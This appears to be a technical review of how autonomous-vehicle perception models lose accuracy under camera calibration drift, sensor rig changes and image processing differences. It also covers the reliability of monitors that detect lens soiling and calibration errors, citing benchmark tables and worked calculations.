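An angular error of half a degree shifts an object's measured position sideways by 0.44 metres at 50 metres and 0.87 metres at 100. The shift at 50 metres is almost the width of a pedestrian, which is about half a metre. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres of space on each side. At 100 metres, the error is just enough to place the car's edge over the lane marking, and software could mistake a car in the next lane for one starting to cut in.

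Tilting the camera up or down by the same amount can be worse. In the earlier flat-road example, the estimated distance to a car 50 metres away becomes either 39 or 71 metres, depending on the direction of the tilt.

The usual scores are fairly tolerant of sideways errors. The strictest nuScenes distance limit is 0.5 metres, and the benchmark covers objects up to 50 metres away. At that range, an error of half a degree displaces an object by 0.44 metres, which would turn a correct detection into a false one only in combination with the detector's other errors. A small drop in score at half a degree therefore doesn't show that the displacement is harmless to path planning.

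### Accuracy with injected errors

Researchers usually test calibration errors by changing the stored calibration values and leaving the recorded images unchanged. Narayanan and colleagues did this with a detector that combines cameras and lidar. Its alignment module compares the feature maps from the two sensor types and learns to correct the offset between them. The table shows the nuScenes detection score (NDS) when the camera positions contain errors and the lidar is unchanged.

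| Injected error | Without module | With module |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2 | 74.8 |
| 0.5° and 5 cm | 70.8 | 73.4 |
| 1° and 10 cm | 67.9 | 71.6 |

With a calibration error of half a degree, the detector kept 96.7 per cent of its score without the module and 98.1 per cent with it. At 2°, the detector scored 6.5 points higher with the module than without it, but the module already added 1.6 points under perfect calibration. The lidar limits the possible damage, since the complete system kept 87.9 per cent of its NDS even when every camera failed.

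A detector that has only cameras is more exposed. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *NCGR*, modified the camera detector BEVFormer. If the stored camera angle is wrong, a point of its bird's-eye grid lands at the wrong place r in the image, and NCGR moves the point before BEVFormer collects features there:

r′ = r + g · δ

A small network predicts the shift δ for each grid point and camera, up to a tenth of the image's width or height. The factor g, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly each camera is corrected. During training, the model processes the same images with correct and with wrong calibration, and a penalty reduces the differences between the two resulting bird's-eye maps.

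Pan and colleagues compared NCGR with the original BEVFormer and with CAPE, a detector that depends less on exact camera positions. They gave each affected camera its own error, with a rotation about all three axes and a shift of up to 10 centimetres in each direction. The errors were either random, changing with every sample, or fixed throughout the test. The table shows the NDS.

| Rotation per axis | Cameras affected | BEVFormer | CAPE | NCGR |
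|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 51.8 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| Random, up to 3° | 1 | 49.9 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Random, up to 3° | 5 | 47.2 | 49.7 | 49.0 |
| Fixed, 3° | 1 | 48.1 | 50.3 | 48.9 |
| Fixed, 3° | 5 | 41.8 | 45.7 | 43.6 |
| Random, up to 15° | 1 | 46.2 | 46.4 | 48.2 |
| Random, up to 15° | 5 | 28.0 | 33.2 | 39.7 |
| Fixed, 15° | 5 | 24.1 | 28.7 | 33.7 |

NCGR clearly led at 15°, but CAPE did best in every test at 3°, the smallest rotation tested and the closest to plausible drift. The comparison at 15° also favours NCGR because its training included errors of the same kind and size, whereas the other two detectors used their standard training.

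The correction explains only part of the gain. With random errors of up to 15° in five cameras, NCGR scored 11.7 points more than BEVFormer. When Pan and colleagues switched off the correction in the trained model, it still scored 6.3 points more than BEVFormer, probably because it had been trained with wrong calibration. The correction also restored little of the true geometry. In the only network layer where it clearly helped, it reduced the average distance between a projected point and its correct position from 255 to 244 pixels.

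### One camera or all, random or fixed

When only the front camera moved in these tests, the other five still gave the detector good data, and the overall score fell modestly. But that average doesn't show where the errors occur, and the front camera matters most when the car drives straight ahead. An object that passes from its view into a neighbouring camera's may also appear to jump or appear twice.

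Pan and colleagues did not test a shift common to all cameras, which can occur if the cameras share a roof rack that moves or if the whole car tilts. Luggage that lowers the rear by 3 centimetres over a wheelbase of 2.8 metres tilts the car by 0.6°, and a burst tyre that lowers one side by 10 centimetres tilts it by more than 3°. The camera views remain consistent with one another but are all misaligned with the road, so a method that looks for inconsistencies between cameras would find none. Comparing the cameras with the lidar would not help either if the lidar sits on the same rack.

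Fixed errors in the table seem much worse than random ones because the rotations were larger. The fixed errors used the full angle on every axis, so "3°" means a total rotation of about 5.2°, compared with a typical 3° for the random errors. A fairer comparison is with random errors of up to 6° per axis. BEVFormer then scored 48.0 with one camera affected and 40.1 with five, close to the 48.1 and 41.8 for fixed errors.

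Random and fixed errors still affect the detections differently. With five cameras affected, random errors of up to 6° raised BEVFormer's average speed error from 0.39 to 0.55 metres a second, because objects seemed to jump between samples. Fixed errors of 3° raised it only to 0.42, but produced a larger average position error, at 0.99 metres compared with 0.91 for the random errors. Tracking software can average out some of the jumping, but not a fixed error, which displaces the same object in the same direction every time. Slow drift looks like a fixed error over any single journey, so tests with random errors represent it poorly.

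### Are the injected errors realistic?

An error of 15° would move the end of the 10-centimetre bracket by 2.7 centimetres, which suggests a broken mounting more than gradual drift. An error of 0.5° is more plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Narayanan and colleagues describe drift of that size as common in real deployments and cite Levinson and Thrun's *Automatic Online Calibration of Cameras and Lasers* (2013). That paper's abstract describes a way to detect and correct calibration errors during driving. It reports that errors above 0.25° or 10 centimetres are detected within a second, but doesn't give measurements of drift across a fleet. Half a degree is therefore best treated as a convenient test value. Fleet operators and repair workshops could measure actual drift by comparing old and new calibration files, but no such survey seems to have been published.

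The injected tests also differ from moving a camera because they change the stored figures but not the image. When a camera tilts, the horizon and every object move in the image, while the stored figures stay the same. The two errors are nearly equivalent for a detector that relies fully on the stored figures. A detector that ignores them would lose no performance in the injected test, but a real tilt could still mislead it because it has learned to infer distance from height in the image. The good results of detectors that depend less on calibration, such as CAPE, therefore need to be confirmed with cameras that have physically moved.

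## Why can a change that people hardly notice cause a sharp loss?

In the calibration tests, detectors used incorrect calibration values for their cameras. Detectors can also lose much of their accuracy when those values are correct and a person could easily interpret the new images. As with lidars, comparison with a retrained baseline separates the loss into two parts. The old score below is for the original sensor, and the transferred score is for the new sensor without retraining.

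lost information = old score − retrained baseline

mismatch = retrained baseline − transferred score

The name "lost information" is approximate because the baseline also depends on how easily a network learns from the new data. If the new sensor gives an easier view, the figure is negative.

### The same streets from an SUV and a small car

CamShift, a set of 850 simulated scenes that Embacher and colleagues recorded from an SUV and a small car, allows this calculation for cameras. The lenses and resolution are the same on both vehicles, but the small car's cameras are 50 centimetres lower and closer together, by 90 centimetres between front and rear and by 20 between left and right. The table shows mAP for six detectors. For the last column, the detectors were trained on computer-generated images that used the SUV recordings to recreate the view from the small car's camera positions.

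| Detector | SUV | Small car, retrained | Small car, transferred | Small car, re-rendered training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | 63.3 | 61.1 | 50.8 | 52.1 |
| BEVFormer-S (single images) | 59.5 | 56.6 | 48.8 | 50.6 |
| BEVDet | 44.2 | 41.9 | 29.4 | 29.5 |
| DETR3D | 51.6 | 46.1 | 29.7 | 43.1 |
| PETR | 46.8 | 43.6 | 14.9 | 35.1 |
| StreamPETR | 57.5 | 52.7 | 17.3 | 44.8 |

StreamPETR scores 40.2 points lower on the small car. The harder view, in which nearby vehicles hide more of the road, accounts for only 4.8 of those points, and mismatch accounts for the other 35.4. BEVFormer loses 2.2 points to the harder view and 10.3 to mismatch.

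The reverse test confirms that a poor view is not the main problem. A StreamPETR model trained on the small car scored 52.7 on that car but only 18.3 on the SUV, although the SUV's cameras have the better view.

The detectors mainly had trouble placing objects. On the small car, StreamPETR's average position error was 0.61 metres with retraining and 1.22 metres without it, while BEVFormer's was 0.45 metres with retraining and 0.61 metres without it. Under the nuScenes rules, this average includes only boxes within 2 metres of a real object. Boxes scattered at random over a circle of that radius would be 1.33 metres off on average, so without retraining, StreamPETR placed even these boxes little better than chance.

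### Why the detector's design matters

When the cameras move and the calibration is updated, the points in BEVFormer's bird's-eye grid stay in place and only where the model looks in the images changes. Embacher and colleagues believe this is why both versions of BEVFormer lose the least performance.

PETR instead gives every image feature a code describing the 3D positions the feature could come from. The network learns to work with the codes that the training cameras produce, and cameras in other places produce different codes. StreamPETR builds on PETR and carries information about objects from one frame to the next. DETR3D uses the calibration much as BEVFormer does, but its points move each time it revises a proposal, and those revisions may become fitted to the training cameras. BEVDet works in the opposite direction from BEVFormer, estimating a depth for each image feature and using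 it to place the feature on the bird's-eye map.

These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them separately. The detectors differ in several ways at once, including input image size.

Training on re-rendered images recovered 27.5 of the 35.4 points that StreamPETR lost to mismatch, but only 0.1 of BEVDet's 12.5. In a control experiment that suggests why, Embacher and colleagues re-rendered the SUV images from their original positions, trained the detectors on them and tested on ordinary SUV images. Five detectors scored 4 to 6 points lower than after normal training, but BEVDet fell from 44.2 to 24.6. Because the geometry was unchanged, small flaws in the rendered images must have caused the drop. BEVDet is thus fairly tolerant of a new viewpoint but very sensitive to a slight change in appearance.

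The losses may differ in size on real vehicles. The images are simulated, and 50 centimetres is a large change in height compared with the difference between two similar cars. The detectors also received the correct new calibration, which a car with a bent bracket would not have.

### Camera traces in visual encoders

A visual encoder is the part of a model that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, for later parts to use. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) examines what 47 general-purpose encoders retain about the camera and the image processing. Some were trained to name the object in a picture and some, like CLIP, to match pictures with captions. Others were self-supervised, which here means trained without labels to recognise altered copies of the same picture.

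The group left the encoders unchanged and trained a linear classifier, which only computes weighted sums, to recover technical details about each image from its embedding. Any later layer of a network can easily use details that such a simple method can recover. With the best caption-trained encoders, the classifier identified which of six JPEG settings an image had, and which of three levels of sharpening, more than 80 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 17 and 33 per cent of the time, respectively. The JPEG settings were all of fairly high quality, so people would hardly notice the differences.

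Identifying the camera was harder. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr and masked the central 95 per cent of each image so that the classifier could not infer the camera from the subject. The classifier identified the right manufacturer out of nine more than 20 per cent of the time with every caption-trained encoder, and more than 30 per cent of the time with some. Random guessing would be right 11 per cent of the time.

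These traces can affect recognition. In one test, the group classified each picture by the labels of the pictures with the most similar embeddings. For some encoders, accuracy rose when only pictures of the correct class shared the test picture's JPEG setting, and fell when only pictures of the wrong classes did. When the settings were random, accuracy was usually only slightly lower than when all pictures had the same setting.

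Another test used 730 pairs of photographs, each showing one scene taken with a smartphone and an older digital camera. Given one photograph, the encoder had to find its partner in a collection. Every encoder did worse when the rest of the collection came from the same type of camera as the given photograph. Some encoders that were nearly perfect when the rest came from the other type fell below 85 per cent. In those failures, the encoder scored a different scene from the same type of camera as a closer match than the same scene from the other type.

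A driving model could learn a similar association if, for example, a manufacturer recorded most motorways with one camera and most city streets with another. Traces of the motorway camera would then make pedestrians seem less likely. If all the training images come from a single camera, its traces are the same in every image and predict nothing, but a new camera can still shift all the embeddings away from the values that later layers learned to use. These experiments used general photographs, so we cannot infer from them how many objects a driving detector would miss.

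### Training on one sensor rig

When all the training data comes from one rig, training does not favour rules that also work on other rigs. Suppose the camera is 1.5 metres high and has a focal length of 1,140 pixels. A network could learn the flat-road formula Z = f · h / v′ and take the height h from the calibration. It could also learn the shortcut Z = 1,710 / v′, because 1,140 times 1.5 is 1,710. Both rules give the same answers on all training and test images from that rig. On a car with the same camera mounted 1 metre high, the shortcut places a vehicle 50 metres away at 75 metres.

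Many different models fit the training data equally well, and chance influences which one training produces. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained ten models to recognise diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, changing only the random starting values in the last stage of training. The models' scores varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. In two of the models, the relation between confidence and accuracy was nearly identical on the four familiar camera types but clearly different on the new one.

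If poorer images were the whole problem, all ten models should have lost about the same amount. The differences suggest that they had learned different rules that produced similar results on the usual test. The test on the new camera used only 287 images, but the probability that chance alone would produce such a difference in variation is 0.7 per cent, according to a statistical test.

More varied training data reduces this reliance on one sensor to some extent. Bader and colleagues trained the camera version of the detector BEVFusion on small portions of data from six simulated rigs, using no more data in total than they had from one rig. On three new rigs, it scored 38, 71 and 48 per cent lower than detectors trained on those rigs. The mixture improved average performance on new rigs, but the best single-rig training results were still higher. Six rigs may be too few for a network to learn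 a general rule, especially with so little data from each.

### Fine texture

Networks may also rely on fine patterns that people ignore. Suppose a slight blur spreads each point of an image into a soft spot with a standard deviation of s pixels. A striped pattern that repeats every p pixels then keeps this share of its contrast:

exp(−2π² s² / p²)

A blur with s = 1 leaves 11 per cent of the contrast in a pattern that repeats every 3 pixels, and 98 per cent in one that repeats every 30 pixels. A car 50 metres away is about 41 pixels wide in the nuScenes front camera, so its overall shape would remain visible but the pattern of its radiator grille would not. A person can still recognise the car easily, but a network that relies on the grille cannot.

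The JPEG and sharpening traces show that encoders register such fine detail, but the evidence that it causes most failures is mixed. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) finds that relying on particular frequencies (patterns of a particular fineness) helps when altered images keep most of their texture and harms when the texture changes, as in drawings. Contrary to the usual account, *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) finds that networks based most of their decisions on a few coarse patterns in tasks where texture matters most, although finer patterns would have predicted the answer better. Such a network could cope with a slight blur but fail when stray light or a new tone curve changes the brightness of large areas.

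### Stored normalisation statistics

Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each feature x:

y = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

The layer's mean μ and standard deviation σ come from the training data and stay fixed afterwards. Training also sets γ and β. Suppose a feature had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 during training, and a new camera with lower contrast changes these to 7 and 1. After subtracting μ and dividing by σ, the values centre on −1.5 instead of 0 and have half their usual spread. The next layer therefore receives values that were rare in training. Recomputing μ and σ from the new camera's images would correct both the centre and the spread without labels.

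In *Agent-Wise Test-Time Normalization for Camera-Based Cooperative Perception with Corrupted Collaborators*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated cars that share camera features. They added heavy artificial fog to the other cars' images and left the receiving car's images clean. Recomputing the statistics for the affected cars raised average precision from 29–37 to 43–59, depending on the model. One model scored 57 when all the images were clean.

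Wang and colleagues also showed that wrong statistics alone can reduce accuracy. When they calculated one set of statistics from a car with clean images and others with images degraded by fog or other causes, the first car's accuracy from its own cameras fell from 38.3 to between 31.6 and 34.7, depending on the type of degradation. Its images and the network's weights had not changed.

Recomputing the statistics did not fix the loss when something covered part of the other cars' view, because rescaling cannot restore missing content. Recomputing can also increase error. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) tests networks that estimate a spacecraft's orientation. Recomputing every layer's statistics on synthetic images raised one network's error on those images from 1.03 to 1.39 radians. The network's other weights had been fitted to the old statistics.

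### Memorised geometry

A network that has learned the shortcut Z = 1,710 / v′ has in effect memorised its camera's height. Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM3R*, looked for this kind of error in detectors that estimate 3D positions from a single image. Raising the camera by ΔH moves an object at distance z down the image by f · ΔH / z pixels. Networks often use an object's row in the image to judge its distance, with lower rows meaning closer objects. If the estimate falls by β metres for each pixel, then

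error = −β · f · ΔH / z

Objects should therefore seem too close when the camera is raised and too far away when it is lowered. In CARLA, the detector GUP Net did underestimate distances, by 0.63 metres on average, when the camera was 0.76 metres higher than in training, and overestimated them by 0.53 metres when the camera was 0.70 metres lower.

GUP Net's average precision fell from 53.8 to 7.2 when the camera was raised. A detector trained at the new height scored 62.3, higher than the original 53.8, so the whole loss came from the mismatch between training and test camera heights rather than from any loss of information in the higher view. Replacing GUP Net's distance estimates with the true distances raised its score from 7.2 to 39.0, more than any other single correction did. Correcting the box sizes made no difference.

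An average error of 0.63 metres was enough to cause this collapse because the test required the predicted and true boxes to overlap by 70 per cent. A 4.5-metre box that is perfect except for a lengthwise shift fails this test once the shift exceeds about 0.8 metres, so the average error used up most of the allowance. When the required overlap was 50 per cent, the score fell less, from 76.5 to 41.0.

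The flat-road formula tends to err in the opposite direction, so Kumar, Guo and colleagues averaged its result with the network's estimate. This almost eliminated the average distance error at the greater height, but the score rose only to 27.3. Individual boxes can still be wrong when the average error is small, because errors in opposite directions cancel. A single misleading cue therefore probably doesn't explain the whole loss.

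A change in field of view can mislead a network in a similar way. Three of the four detectors that Bader and colleagues tested failed almost completely when the cameras had an unfamiliar field of view. One of their rigs widened it from 65 to 90 degrees with the same number of pixels, which makes everything look about 36 per cent smaller. A network that estimates distance from apparent size alone would then place a car 50 metres away at 78 metres. The detectors were weak even on their own rigs, with an average mAP of between 9 and 16, so the benchmark is a better guide to which changes do harm than to how much a good detector would lose.

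Correct calibration figures can themselves cause a sharp loss. Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors*, tested a network that plans the car's path directly from camera images. They used nuScenes scenes re-rendered as if the cameras had moved one metre lengthwise. With the correct new camera positions, the planned path was on average 6.61 metres from the path the recorded car took, compared with 0.49 metres on the original images. When the group kept the new images but calculated each pixel's 3D position with the old camera positions, the average distance fell to 0.51 metres.

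The planner thus performed better with incorrect figures than with correct ones, because it had learned to use the range of positions that the training cameras produced, and the correct figures took it outside that range. In the calibration tests, by contrast, BEVFormer performed worse with incorrect figures. Updating the calibration after a camera moves is therefore necessary for some models but not enough for others.

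The result does not show that the planner can safely ignore a moved camera. In the same comparison, a planner that received only data on the car's own motion, with no camera images, had an average error of 0.29 metres. A low error on this test is therefore weak evidence that a planner recognises what is in front of it.

### How a threshold sharpens the loss

A gradual change in a detector's output can cause a sudden rise in missed objects. A vehicle usually acts on a detection only if its confidence exceeds a fixed threshold t. If the scores of real pedestrians follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, then

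recall = Φ((m − t) / σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. Suppose the average score is two standard deviations above the threshold, which makes recall 98 per cent. If a sensor change lowers all scores by half a standard deviation, recall is still 93 per cent. It drops to 84 per cent after a shift of one standard deviation and to 50 per cent after a shift of two. The number of missed pedestrians rises from 2 to 16 and then to 50 in every hundred, although the scores have fallen at a steady rate.

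Distant or partly hidden pedestrians score closer to the detection threshold. If their average score is only one standard deviation above it, a drop of one standard deviation lowers recall from 84 to 50 per cent. This fits the tests of image processing and blur, in which detectors lost small objects first.

A fixed confidence threshold cannot explain the large drops in mAP, however. mAP depends on how a detector ranks its detections, so lowering every confidence by the same amount leaves it unchanged. A vehicle could therefore miss half the pedestrians while its detector's mAP stayed the same. The drops in CamShift result more from the distance limits in the scoring. A detection fails once its position error exceeds the limit, much as a vehicle misses an object once the detector's confidence falls below the threshold.

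If confidence falls evenly, engineers can choose a new threshold, but they need labelled data from the new sensor to do it well. Recomputed normalisation statistics can only partly replace this data. In the spacecraft tests, recomputing one layer's statistics on real images lowered the error, but the system's margins of error for its estimates were still based on synthetic images and remained unreliable.

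### Changes that cost little

Many sensor changes cause no sharp loss. In *Neural Network Generalization*, Liu, Lian and colleagues (2019) simulated different cameras in the same street scenes and trained a car detector for each camera. The table gives average precision, which varied by up to about one point between repeated training runs, so the smallest differences mean little.

| Change of camera | Old score | Retrained baseline | Transferred score | Lost information | Mismatch |
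|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monochrome to colour sensor | 78.6 | 79.5 | 78.6 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| Exposure set for the central area, then for the brightest area | 79.3 | 71.2 | 70.6 | 8.1 | 0.5 |
| Monochrome, 8 to 10 bits per reading | 78.6 | 78.6 | 62.3 | 0.0 | 16.3 |
| Colour, 10 to 16 bits per reading | 79.0 | 79.2 | 71.8 | −0.2 | 7.4 |

How easily people notice a camera change is evidently a poor guide to how much it will harm a network's performance. Going from 8 to 10 bits lowered the detector's performance by 16 points, even though the new images contain more detail and the difference is hard to see outside deep shadow. Changing from black and white to colour, which a person would notice at once, hardly reduced performance.

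The exposure result has a different cause. Setting the exposure for the brightest area, often the sky, left cars too dark. Retraining recovered almost none of this loss, though it had recovered all of the loss with the extra bits, so engineers would have to correct the exposure itself.

Changes in tone mapping had effects similar to those of changes in bit depth. Liu, Lian and colleagues found that detectors performed about equally well across a range of gamma exponents if the training and test images used the same exponent. Accuracy dropped when the two exponents differed by more than about 0.1. The *ISP4ML* simulation showed that an ISP tuned to the new sensor can prevent some of this mismatch.

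These detectors were each trained from scratch on only 3,000 simulated images, which may have made them more sensitive than a current model. Small losses also occurred in other settings. A 40-beam lidar could replace a similar 64-beam one with almost no loss, and real recordings from 64- and 32-beam lidars showed much less mismatch than simulated ones.

### Are larger pretrained models less affected?

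Larger models trained on more varied images usually lose less accuracy when the appearance of images changes. In the camera-exposure experiments, the largest classifier lost much less than a standard ResNet-50. D'Amour and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with BiT, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images. When they greatly reduced the contrast, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 75.9 to 9.1 per cent and BiT's from 86.2 to 46.2 per cent.

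BiT's accuracy still fell by 40 points, and its accuracy on low-contrast images still depended partly on chance. Across 30 training runs that differed only in their random starting values, the standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.1 points on normal images and 1.9 points on low-contrast ones. Pretraining had raised the average accuracy but did not determine which cues each network used.

The type of training seems to matter at least as much as size. Ramos and colleagues tested self-supervised and caption-trained encoders, with the largest of each kind having about a billion parameters, and the self-supervised ones generally contained weaker traces of image processing. Self-supervised training usually includes strong random changes to colour and sharpness, which make processing details useless for the task. When the team added such changes to the training of a CLIP-type model, traces of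 image processing became much weaker and affected recognition less. Traces of the camera also became weaker, but less consistently. Some caption-trained encoders had weak JPEG traces without this training, so it cannot be the only explanation.

Pretraining has been less reliable against changes in geometry. Hashimoto and colleagues added a large pretrained 3D model to an existing planner. With the cameras 0.7 metres lower, this reduced the average path error from 5.01 to 0.90 metres. With the cameras moved one metre lengthwise, the error fell only from 7.10 to 6.61 metres. VR-Drive, a planner trained on images re-rendered from many camera positions, had an error of 0.72 metres in the same test.

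CamShift and the benchmark by Bader and colleagues both used ResNet-50, a small image encoder by current standards. A larger encoder might reduce the losses they measured, particularly those caused by changes in appearance. It would probably help PETR and StreamPETR less with a new viewpoint, because their position codes depend on where the cameras are and would still take unfamiliar values.

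## Can a vehicle tell that its own sensors have degraded?

A detector's confidence scores are a poor guide to whether its input is still good. In the image-processing tests by Molloy and colleagues, for example, average confidence rose as the images became blurrier. Engineers therefore build separate monitors to recognise when a vehicle's sensing has become unreliable, a task called degradation detection. Some monitors look for dirt on the lens, and others compare two sensors to find calibration drift. On the road, neither kind has a clean image or a correct calibration to compare with.

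### Finding dirt on the lens

The supplier Valeo published two early soiling detectors for surround-view cameras. For the first, *SoilingNet* (Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues, 2019) collected 76,448 images by keeping every tenth frame of short videos. Annotators outlined each patch of dirt and marked it as opaque if it hid everything behind it, or as transparent if it blurred or distorted the view but left the colours of the scene recognisable.

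The soiling monitor splits the image into 64-by-64-pixel tiles and classifies each one. It shares its first stage, the encoder, with the networks that detect objects and segment the image, so it needs only three extra layers and can run on a low-power chip. But a sensor change that disrupts the encoder's features could impair the object detector and the monitor at the same time.

SoilingNet found about 99 per cent of the soiled tiles, but between 29 and 41 per cent of its alarms were wrong, depending on the camera. Just over half of the collected images showed dirt, far more than a car would normally record, so the share of wrong alarms would be higher in ordinary driving. The network often classified motion blur at high speed as transparent soiling. A version trained only on front and rear cameras did worse on the side cameras. Because the monitor is a learned model, a change on the sensor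 side can degrade it too.

Early soiling detectors assigned each image tile to its most likely class, which can hide soiling. If a network rates a tile as 47 per cent clean, 35 per cent opaque, 13 per cent semi-transparent and 5 per cent transparent, the detector labels it clean, although the three kinds of soiling add up to 53 per cent. Das, Křížek and colleagues (2020), in *TiledSoilingNet*, instead trained a network to estimate what share of each tile every class covers. They used 105,987 images, and the typical error was about 10 percentage points per class. A manufacturer can then set the cleaning system to start at a chosen amount of coverage. The added layers run about ten times as fast as those of a network that labels every pixel.

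Das and colleagues also tested classification, using 16 tiles per image. The network misclassified fewer than 1 per cent of soiled tiles as clean, but 9 per cent of clean tiles as soiled. It classified opaque dirt correctly in 89 per cent of cases, but transparent soiling in only 58 per cent. It often misclassified clouds above open motorways and areas overexposed by the sun as opaque dirt.

Both tests measured only whether the network found the dirt. How much the dirt affects object detection depends largely on what it covers, so an alarm from these networks is a reason to trust part of the image less, but it does not measure how many objects the detector is missing.

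Carmakers rarely publish figures for the monitors in their current cars. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter from the US road-safety agency, gives one hint of newer work by mentioning that Tesla's December 2024 release notes announced improved camera cleaning and handling of blocked views.

### Comparing lidar points with image edges

A tilted camera can still produce a sharp image, so a calibration monitor usually needs a second sensor. One common method compares the outlines of objects, which tend to show up in both lidar and camera data. When a laser beam passes from the side of a car to the road behind it, the measured range jumps, and the image often shows an edge between light and dark at the same place.

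The software collects N lidar points at such jumps and projects them onto the image with the stored extrinsic calibration T. It then calculates how far they land from the nearest image edge, on average:

J(T) = (1/N) · Σ d(π(T p_i))

Here p_i is a lidar point, π is the projection from metres to pixels, and d is the distance to the nearest edge. A monitor can compare J for the stored calibration with J for slightly different ones. If a small rotation lowers J clearly and repeatedly, the stored calibration is probably wrong. A correction method searches for the calibration with the lowest J.

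Rotation is easier to detect this way than a change of position. With the nuScenes front camera, half a degree of rotation shifts every point near the middle of the image by about 10 pixels, whatever its distance. If the camera moves 10 centimetres sideways, a point 10 metres away shifts by 11 pixels, but one 50 metres away shifts by only 2. When most of the useful edges are at similar distances, a small rotation can be hard to distinguish from a sideways movement, because both shift the points almost identically.

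Newer methods often replace the edges with a trained network that predicts where each projected point belongs in the image. *Online Target-less Radar-LiDAR-Camera Extrinsic Calibration via Joint Optimization* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses such a network and adds radar as a third sensor. It requires the three calibrations to agree, so that converting a radar point directly into camera coordinates gives the same result as converting it through the lidar. A reliable pair of sensors can then help correct a less reliable pair.

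The group tested the method on three one-minute urban drives at up to 21 kilometres an hour, changing the camera's stored angle by up to 5° and its stored position by up to 50 centimetres. An existing network applied to each pair of sensors separately left an average radar-camera rotation error of 2.0°, which the method reduced to about 0.7°. The method hardly changed the lidar-camera result, leaving rotation errors of 0.4° to 0.8° and position errors of about 35 centimetres.

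This method would be useful for correcting calibration after a hard knock. It is too coarse for the half-degree drift that researchers usually consider plausible, because its remaining error is about as large as the drift. Shin and colleagues also started every run from a wrong calibration, so their results don't show whether the method would leave a correct calibration unchanged.

### When a correction makes the calibration worse

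Ma and Yan (2026) examined that danger in *Auditing Targetless Camera–LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use*, using recordings from Argoverse 2, another public driving dataset. They added either small errors (0.5° to 2° and 2 to 10 centimetres) or large ones (5° to 10° and 20 to 35 centimetres), then tried to remove them by matching lidar points to image edges. The table shows the change in average error, with a plus sign where the correction made it worse.

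| Method | Injected error | Rotation error | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges in one frame | Small | +5.0° | +25 cm |
| Edges in one frame | Large | −0.2° | +13 cm |
| Edges in 20 frames | Small | +2.6° | +33 cm |
| Edges in 20 frames | Large | −2.5° | +18 cm |
| Learned edges in 20 frames | Small | +0.3° | +33 cm |
| Learned edges in 20 frames | Large | −5.2° | +14 cm |

Using 20 frames reduced large rotation errors, and a network trained to find object outlines reduced them further, although that test covered only nine recordings. No method helped with small errors, which are more likely on the road. None reduced the position error either, yet two of these corrections would have passed a test that measured only rotation.

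The search found calibrations with a low J, but the lowest J often belonged to a wrong calibration. Leaves, shadows and road texture also produce image edges, and lidar points can line up with those by accident. When Ma and Yan started the search from the true calibration on nuScenes recordings, it still moved 8° to 10° away in more than nine out of ten scenes.

A vehicle cannot compare a proposed correction with the truth, so the pair looked for a warning sign it could observe. They repeated each search from several starting points and measured how closely the answers agreed. With 20 frames, close agreement was a fairly good sign that a correction would help. The answers agreed more closely for a helpful correction than for a harmful one about 76 per cent of the time for large errors and 81 per cent for small ones.

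An older confidence score shows how such figures can mislead, because it mostly distinguished large errors from small ones rather than good corrections from bad. For single frames, it ranked corrections properly 75 per cent of the time when small and large errors were mixed, but only 51 per cent of the time among small errors, barely above chance, and 65 per cent among large ones.

Ma and Yan then built a guard that would accept a correction only if repeated searches and neighbouring stretches of the recording agreed. To choose its threshold, they examined 2,748 proposed corrections from 15 recordings. Only 90 brought the calibration closer to the truth. No threshold accepted helpful corrections while rejecting harmful ones reliably enough, so the final guard accepted none.

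A further test on 15 recordings measured the effect on software that estimates the car's path from camera and lidar. The software's typical position error was 7.5 metres with the uncorrected calibration and 4.5 metres with the true one. Applying every proposed correction raised the error to 20.5 metres. The guarded system had exactly the same error as the uncorrected one, so it was safe but gave no benefit.

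This negative result applies to edge matching with one camera under artificial drift, and a better matching method could still pass the same tests. It is a good argument for separating detection from correction, because a vehicle that detects possible drift can give less weight to the combined camera and lidar data, or request a workshop visit, without replacing its stored calibration values with a guess.

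### Why most alarms can be false

The guard failed partly because helpful corrections were so rare, and monitors for dirt or glare have a similar problem with degraded frames. Suppose a monitor catches 95 per cent of degraded frames and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of clean ones. If one frame in 1,000 is degraded, the chance that an alarm is right is

0.95 · 0.001 / (0.95 · 0.001 + 0.01 · 0.999) ≈ 0.09

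In a million frames, the monitor flags 950 of the 1,000 degraded ones and wrongly flags 9,990 of the rest, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms are right. At 30 frames a second, it raises about 18 false alarms a minute.

The published soiling networks would do worse under the same assumption. At TiledSoilingNet's error rates, if one tile in 1,000 were soiled, only about one in 90 tile alarms would be correct.

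How often an alarm is correct depends heavily on the conditions. On a slushy road where one frame in ten is degraded, 91 per cent of the first monitor's alarms are correct, with no change to its software. A vehicle could therefore use other information, such as whether the wipers are running, to decide how much evidence it needs.

One remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row. If errors in successive frames were independent, three consecutive false alarms would occur in one in a million clean sequences. The monitor would still catch 86 per cent of degraded sequences, and more than 99 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

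But errors in successive frames are not independent. A cloud that resembles mud in one frame looks almost the same a thirtieth of a second later. Suppose a clean frame that follows a false alarm has a 90 per cent chance of causing another. The chance of three in a row is 0.01 · 0.9 · 0.9, or 0.8 per cent, not much lower than the 1 per cent for a single frame. Even if every correct alarm lasted all three frames, only 10 or 11 per cent of three-frame alarms would be right.

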